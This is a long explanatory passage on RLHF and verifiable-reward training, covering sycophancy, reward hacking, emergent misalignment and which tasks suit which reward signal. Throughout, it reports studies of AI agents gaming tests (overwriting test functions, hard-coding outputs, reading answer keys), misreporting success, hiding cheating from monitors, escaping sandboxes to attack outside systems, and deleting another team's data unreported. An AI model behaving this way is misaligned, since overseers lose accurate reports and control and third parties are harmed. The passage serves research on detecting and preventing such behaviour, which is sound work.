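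OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But that trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model could do well on these just as it could on the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

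The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when user trials went well.

### Wrong answers that convince people

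Users may like flattery even when they could recognise it. Preference training may also make errors harder to recognise, which would be more serious. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid evaluators.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one model against a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found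 that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but the evaluators became easier to convince. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
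| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models' training as before, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

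The programming reward was a weak verifier chosen to imitate human judgement, so the direct evidence about learned preferences comes from the question-answering task, which also has the experiment's most serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

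Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after fixing both problems and switching to a newer policy model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they made the missing information unavailable again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators.

Wen's team replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cut off long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check long documents. That fairly describes some rating work, but a policy that can't see the passage has little chance to earn reward by being right, and most developers would try to avoid this. The experiment is good evidence that people become easier to mislead when a policy trains against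 a judge that can't check its claims. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF in which both the policy and the judge have the information they need.

### Helping raters find errors

If the problem is that people miss errors, the remedy is to help them judge. One way is to show them the consequences of a response, as in Liang's simulated shop. Another is to give them a model that looks for mistakes.

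In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote a description of each bug. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the critic with ordinary RLHF. The contractors' preference labels were more reliable because they already knew about at least one bug and could check whether a critique had found it.

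On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to mark down good code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. These figures measure the quality of critiques, not how much a policy improves when trained on labels from assisted raters.

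Assistance could also make raters less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who used an AI assistant to check claims about which the assistant was less confident. The assistant was significantly less accurate than the raters on these claims, so raters who trusted it too much could have replaced correct judgements with wrong ones.

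## What goes wrong when models are trained to pass checks

A check covers only part of a response, and training rewards whatever satisfies that part. A policy can therefore learn to pass without doing the task. It can also get worse in ways the check doesn't measure, such as guessing when it should say it doesn't know or writing reasoning that people can't follow.

### How to pass without doing the task

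The Fibonacci function in an earlier example had to return the right values for 0, 1 and 10. This one does:

```python
def fibonacci(n):
    answers = {0: 0, 1: 1, 10: 55}
    return answers.get(n, 0)
```

The function looks up the three tested values and returns 0 for any other input, so for an input of 7 it returns 0 instead of 13. To write this function, a policy only needs access to the test inputs, either through examples in the prompt or through a test file it can open.

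The verifier gives the lookup table the same reward as a real solution. In a GRPO group of eight programs, the lookup table's advantage is +2.65 if the other seven fail, but only +0.38 if six of them pass. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the problems that the policy can rarely solve honestly.

An agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) may be able to change the check itself. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B earned rewards for solving programming problems but could also overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that evaluated its code. In every run, the model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps, without being prompted to or trained on examples of cheating. It then cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

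An agent can also find the answer somewhere it isn't supposed to look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required them to find a hidden string, called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the files of the evaluation system. On average, models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The flags they submitted were correct, and the verifier had no way to detect how a model had obtained them.

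### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

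| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This imprecision makes the order of the best models uncertain, but it can't explain the gap between them and the worst models.

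Low rates of shortcut-taking may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

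The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of an agent's reasoning and actions. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tests, but researchers can count only the misbehavior they detect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported their success in around 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a failing test and then said it had converted them all.

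All these rates describe finished models, whose developers combined many kinds of training. Experiments that compare a model before and after training on tasks it can cheat on give better evidence of what that training causes.

### When cheating leads to worse behaviour

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). A model can't learn a cheat that it never tries, so the researchers first gave their model descriptions of some cheats, in one version of the experiment by training it on synthetic documents and in another by putting the descriptions in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks that were vulnerable to these cheats and came from Anthropic's real training environments. One cheat was to exit the program before any test had run, with a code that signalled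 success.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful ones. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage the detection of reward hacking. It also cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour that was not itself rewarded.

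MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies. One was to stop the model from cheating during training, which prevented the wider misbehaviour. Another was RLHF safety training, which helped only if its prompts were varied. With ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave when working as an agent.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't break any rules, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to break rules in general.

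In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at UK AISI with open models and found a less consistent effect. They scored each model by its average rate of misbehaviour across six tests. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the model not to use them, every model still learned to cheat under most KL penalty settings. The most misaligned of these models scored between 4.0% and 6.4%.

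With synthetic documents and no hints in the prompt, two versions of Olmo learned to cheat, but two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI did not. The highest misalignment score in this setting was 12.8%, for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Of those 12.8 points, 10.8 came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. A comparison model that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat also became more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole score.

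Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this effect. In these open models, some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

In a later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking, without teaching it the cheats separately. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer that had not put much effort into preventing reward hacking.

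In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

The misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 experiment. The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or pursued reward beyond the current task. It therefore did well on ordinary alignment tests, and they warn that this kind of problem is very hard to notice with such tests.

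One of their simulations was based on a real incident. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. In the simulation, Anthropic's model also used Hugging Face to try to get the answer key, and tried to take over the grader.

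Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their experiment shows that reward hacking can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in July. Anthropic could not find a single root cause when it assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models.

### Guessing and confidence

A policy can also learn bad habits, such as guessing, without cheating. Suppose it has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Training therefore favours the guess, however unlikely it is to be right.

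*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. Most benchmarks also score answers as right or wrong, so developers would get lower scores if their models admitted uncertainty.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c and the chance of being right is p, answering earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, answering pays if the policy is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 3 it has to be more than 75% confident. A 20% guess loses 0.6 on average when the penalty is 1. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model knows how cautious to be.

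Early in training, a policy may have only a 20% chance of solving a problem that it could learn to solve with practice. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer would teach it to say "I don't know" instead, and once every sampled answer is "I don't know", the group provides no training signal. A developer could avoid this by adding the penalty late in training, when the policy's success rates are closer to their final level.

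The penalty also leaves out how confident the policy is when it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence, q, along with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. This is the same squared penalty under which honest forecasts score best on average.

A policy with a 20% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 if it states 20% confidence, and 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45 if it states 90%. If its chance of being right is p, an honest policy receives p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

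The reward needs both parts. With only the squared penalty, a policy could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues found that training on correctness alone made stated confidence less accurate. They also found that training with the combined reward made it more accurate without reducing the number of right answers.

### Whether the written reasoning matters

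Checking answers against a key also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), an early study from OpenAI, found that training only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made solutions harder for people to check.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a larger model for writing correct solutions that the small model accepted, and trained it to write wrong solutions that fooled the small model. They repeated this several times, retraining the small model on the new solutions. People with limited time became better at checking the correct solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. The easier-to-check solutions were also less accurate than those of a model trained only for correctness.

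Even readable reasoning may have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) introduced two measures to test this in their paper *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. For the first, called causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its final answer after the first few words as after the full reasoning, the score is close to zero.

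For the second measure, sufficiency, the researchers remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another language model to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass even if some steps are missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles with rewards for correct answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. In one task, rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

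They then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, this model was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning seems to have been useful for only some of the puzzles. Results from a 3-billion-parameter model on short puzzles are weak evidence about long mathematical proofs, which a model is much less likely to produce without working through the steps.

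Two remedies improved both measures. One was to fine-tune the model on a small set of worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where the reasoning had scored near zero, larger sets of solutions also raised final accuracy to roughly 50–63%, compared with about 30% without them.

The other remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then see the question in both attempts. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question from the reasoning, and the gains remained.

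Basing rewards on the content of a model's reasoning can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat.

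Models can also cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning when there is no penalty of this kind. In some of UK AISI's runs, models reasoned about solving a problem properly and then submitted a cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often with a strong KL penalty, perhaps because the penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's while the reward changed the final code.

### Remedies for cheating

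Hidden tests are the simplest defence against the lookup table. If the verifier also runs the Fibonacci function on 7 and 12, or on new random inputs each time, a function that only returns the three known values no longer earns a reward. The developer needs a reliable way to compute the right outputs, such as a slower program already known to be correct.

Hidden tests are less useful for detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added very little. Failing a hidden test doesn't prove that an agent hard-coded the outputs, because an honest program with a bug can fail too. Hidden tests also provide no protection if the agent can rewrite the program that runs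 them.

Developers can make tampering harder by improving the training environment, for example by running the tests on a separate machine, resetting the test files before scoring, and blocking access to the internet and the answer key. But an environment designed for today's models may have weaknesses that a more capable model will find, and a large training run has many environments to secure. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models over time and suspects that updated training environments are the reason.

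When developers can't remove every weakness, they can use a monitor to look for cheating during training. *Steering RL Training* compares penalizing flagged answers with leaving them out of the update.

Training can favor cheating even when a monitor catches most cheats, if the penalty is too small. Suppose passing the check earns a reward of 1, honest attempts pass 5% of the time, and a monitor catches 90% of cheats and reduces their reward to 0. A cheat still earns 0.1 on average, twice as much as an honest attempt. If caught cheats instead receive −1, a cheat earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and training discourages cheating.

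The policy may then learn another cheat that the monitor catches only 20% of the time. This cheat gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training makes it more common. Leaving flagged answers out of the update has the same weakness, because cheats the monitor misses still get full reward. A monitor used in training can therefore make the remaining cheats harder to find, so developers need a separate monitor to measure how much cheating is left.

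Instructions can reduce cheating after training, but they don't eliminate it. Kouremetis first told models to solve the tasks legitimately, then used a harsher prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Under the harshest prompt, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more in response to the prompts. The models that continued to cheat relied less on web searches and more on probing the evaluation system.

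Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the severity of the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a broken security exercise that an agent can't solve without going outside the permitted scope.

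## Which tasks suit which signal

Most comparisons of RLHF and RLVR change both the prompts and the reward, because RLVR runs usually train on mathematics problems and RLHF runs on chat requests. If the RLVR model is better at mathematics, the cause could be the problems or the verifier. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

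Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. They trained each version on 5,000 prompts for 60 rounds, using PPO with the same settings and no KL penalty. The prompts came from three pools: competition mathematics; questions collected from the web, mostly about science and engineering, each with a reference answer; and chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

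The reward came from either a verifier that compared the final answer with the reference or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was never given a reference answer. The evaluation covered mathematics, code and conversation. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard is similar but compares against an early version of GPT-4. The judge for both was a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

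| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
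| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and code scores hardly depended on the training signal or the prompts. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics, yet training on the full chat set with the reward model brought the MATH-500 score within 0.6 points, or three problems, of the verifier's result. Training with the verifier gave slightly higher scores on AIME, which has harder problems. Training on mathematics improved code scores about as much as training on chat did.

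Conversational ability depended on both the training signal and the prompts. Models trained with a verifier scored 35 or below on AlpacaEval, whichever prompts were used. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points when training on mathematics prompts and 12.7 when training on web questions, and using chat prompts raised the score further. The gain on mathematics was plausibly smaller because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, so the reward model adds little useful signal. More verifiable data did not make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

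It is less clear why training with a reward model improves mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning from its preference data. Another possibility is that the base model could already solve these problems some of the time, and almost any reinforcement learning would make it more reliable. Random rewards had a similar effect on an older Qwen model in the spurious-rewards experiments, and none of Yin's main runs included a random-reward control. At least some of the improvement was in reasoning, since reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. By contrast, fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions lowered the MATH-500 score to 65.8.

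The two kinds of skill also improved by different amounts as chat data increased. The MATH-500 score was already 76.4 with 1,000 chat prompts and rose to 79.2 with 5,000, while the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 to 61.2. The larger set also received four times as many rounds of training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more prompts from that of more training.

### Mixing the signals, and their order

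Developers usually want a model that is good at mathematics and conversation. Yin and colleagues tried mixing equal numbers of prompts of each kind, and also training in two stages.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed prompts, verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
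| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

In the mixed runs, the verifier appears to improve mathematics scores slightly and lower the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. The mathematics gain may be due to chance, because when Yin and colleagues repeated the run that used only the reward model with a different random seed, it scored 80.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 on AIME, about as well as the run with the verifier. That repeat run scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, so the loss in conversation is better supported.

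That loss may come partly from the relative size of the two rewards. The verifier gives 0 or 1, while the reward model's scores cover a much wider range, so Yin and colleagues divided those scores by 20 to bring the two ranges closer. A different divisor would change how strongly each half of the data affects the policy, but they did not report trying one.

Training with the verifier first gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run, but each two-stage model received twice as much training as the others, which could explain some of its lead. Both orders scored below the 61.2 on AlpacaEval that chat training reached alone. The drop depended on the second set of prompts as well as the reward. After chat training, a second stage on web questions with a verifier lowered AlpacaEval only to 60.4, while one on mathematics lowered it to 52.2.

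### How far the result carries

A policy trained on a reward model has an advantage on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, because both tests use a language model to judge which answer is better, which is close to what the reward model predicts. Yin and colleagues checked the judge by having Gemini 3.8 Flash score three of the models again. The order stayed the same but the gaps shrank. The lead of chat training over mathematics training fell from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Checking with a second model can't rule out a preference that all such judges share, and neither test measures whether users were better off for following the advice.

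The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.0 on MATH-500 after chat training and 82.4 after training with the verifier. It also held for a small Llama model, but the evidence about mathematics is weak because no form of training helped much. The model's MATH-500 score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8 in all four runs.

All of these models are small, and during training they gave single answers of at most 3,072 tokens, while DeepSeek eventually allowed R1-Zero 65,536. Yin and colleagues did not test long reasoning or agents that take many actions. Over-optimisation may also take more than 60 rounds to appear, so the experiment can't show that a reward model would remain a safe substitute for a verifier in a long training run.

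In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained models on graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions. They argue that an ordinary reward model handles complex problems poorly because it outputs a score without reasoning first. A rule-based verifier also struggles, because the same equation can be written in many ways. In 168 cases where a common matching program disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, human labels supported o3 94% of the time.

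They instead used verifiable rewards to train a language model to reason about several answers and compare them, then used its comparisons as the reward for the policy. They report that this worked better than either an ordinary reward model or a rule-based verifier, on easily checked problems and difficult ones. Both studies found that mathematics training doesn't require a rule-based verifier. Yin's finding that the choice of reward barely matters may hold only for problems with short answers.

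### What makes a task checkable

In a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this verifier's law, and predicted that AI would solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He listed five properties that make verification useful for training: people agree on what a good solution is, solutions can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

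People can agree on what counts as a good solution even when a task has more than one right answer. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of a poem that has to satisfy several constraints. Many poems could satisfy them, and it is easy to check whether a given poem does, but that check would not show whether the poem is any good.

Checking an answer also has to take less work than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, while Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Developers can make checking faster by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or tests, that they can reuse for any number of attempts.

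Automatic checking saves a lot of work because training needs so many verdicts. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers. Marking them by hand at one minute each would take about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. A reward model also avoids this work, by learning from tens of thousands of human judgements and then scoring millions of answers. But those judgements are still less reliable when answers take a long time to check. If checking an essay's facts takes an hour and a rater has five minutes, the rater can judge only how accurate the essay seems.

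Making a task easier to check can also change the task. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can work backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Someone who needs a formula for their work has no options to choose from, so the multiple-choice test measures less of what matters to them.

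Some answers take a long time to verify. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but would take years to test. Delay is a particular problem for reinforcement learning because each update should use answers from the latest policy. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait a month for results, the run would have lasted about 867 years.

The policy also has to be able to try again many times. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and able to give a reward. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel calls a similar property "grindability" and considers it as important as verifiability. A sales negotiation has a clear result, but the policy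 can't repeat it a thousand times with the same customer, who would remember the earlier attempts.

### Applying the properties

Competition mathematics has nearly all of these properties. An answer key doesn't check the reasoning or the explanation. That omission matters to a student learning the method, but hardly to someone who wants only the number.

Software is similar where tests exist. Wei observes that a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. But a visitor won't notice a security flaw or code that nobody else can maintain. It therefore makes sense to use tests to judge a program's behaviour and experienced programmers to judge its design.

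Some medical questions, such as the highest approved dose of a drug, can be checked against an answer key. Whether a particular patient should have an operation is harder to check, because the outcome may take years to appear and nobody can compare the same patient with and without the operation. Doctors may also disagree. Patients' ratings are a poor substitute, because most patients can't tell whether reassuring advice is correct. The remaining option is to use doctors' judgement, either directly or through written criteria.

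Fiction has little that can be checked beyond length and form. Readers can judge a short story soon after reading it, and their enjoyment is much of its purpose, so preference labels measure something close to the goal. However, readers' tastes differ, and a single pooled reward would push every story towards the majority's taste. A novel also takes longer to judge than a single page, and a policy trained on opening pages may learn only to write good openings.

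Much of the task of refusing harmful requests can be made verifiable. A developer can label clear cases "refuse" or "help" in advance, then check what the policy did. The mixture of prompts matters, because if 90% of them are harmful, a policy that refuses everything gets an average reward of 0.9. GRPO would then have difficulty correcting it, because all the sampled answers to a harmless request would be refusals with the same reward of 0. Requests between the extremes, such as a question about how a poison works, need a judgement about who is likely to ask and what the answer would add. People disagree about where to draw that line, so a developer has to choose a standard before training a policy on either signal.

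Forecasts can be checked for correctness, but only after the outcome is known. Developers can avoid the wait by training on questions about past events, which they can score immediately. They must then make sure that the results are not in the policy's pretraining data, or training will reward recall instead of forecasting. They also need many questions, because a single outcome is a noisy reward.

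| Task | Is there an agreed right answer? | Can a policy practise quickly and cheaply? | What would an automatic check miss? | Suitable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Faulty reasoning, unclear explanation | Verifier |
| Software | Many programs can be right; design is disputed | Yes, where tests exist | Untested inputs, maintainability | Verifier for behaviour, preferences for design |
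| Medical advice | For some factual questions | Only on those questions | Whether the advice suits the patient | Answer key for settled facts, doctors' judgement for the rest |
| Fiction | No | Yes for short pieces, less so for novels | Almost everything except length and form | Preferences |
| Refusing a harmful request | In clear cases | Yes | Intent and context in borderline cases | Labels set in advance for clear cases, judgement for the rest |
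| Forecasting | Yes, after the event | Yes on past questions, no on new ones | Whether a good forecast was luck | Verifier, over many questions |
| Judging research proposals | Often disputed | No | The value of research that nobody carried out | Experts' preferences, from several raters |

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals lack almost all the properties that make checking easy. Finding out whether a proposal was good can take months of work, and even then researchers may disagree about whether the result was worth having. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

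Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussing them, while InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If a true ranking exists and raters make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means that each rater is right about 62% of the time, and 72.6% means about 84%. Even if proposals do have a true ranking, a reward model would need many more labels to learn it.

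Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only for judgements in which the researcher had strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from those judgements, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. This figure measures expert agreement on the clearest cases, and is little guide to agreement on a typical pair of proposals.

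Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. About 37% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, an unclear task or ignorance of earlier work. More time or better instructions could remove many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which doing the research could settle. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. No experiment would settle those disagreements, and a reward model that averages the scores would learn a compromise.

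The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, with the lowest at about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers should reach about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but the result is still fragile.

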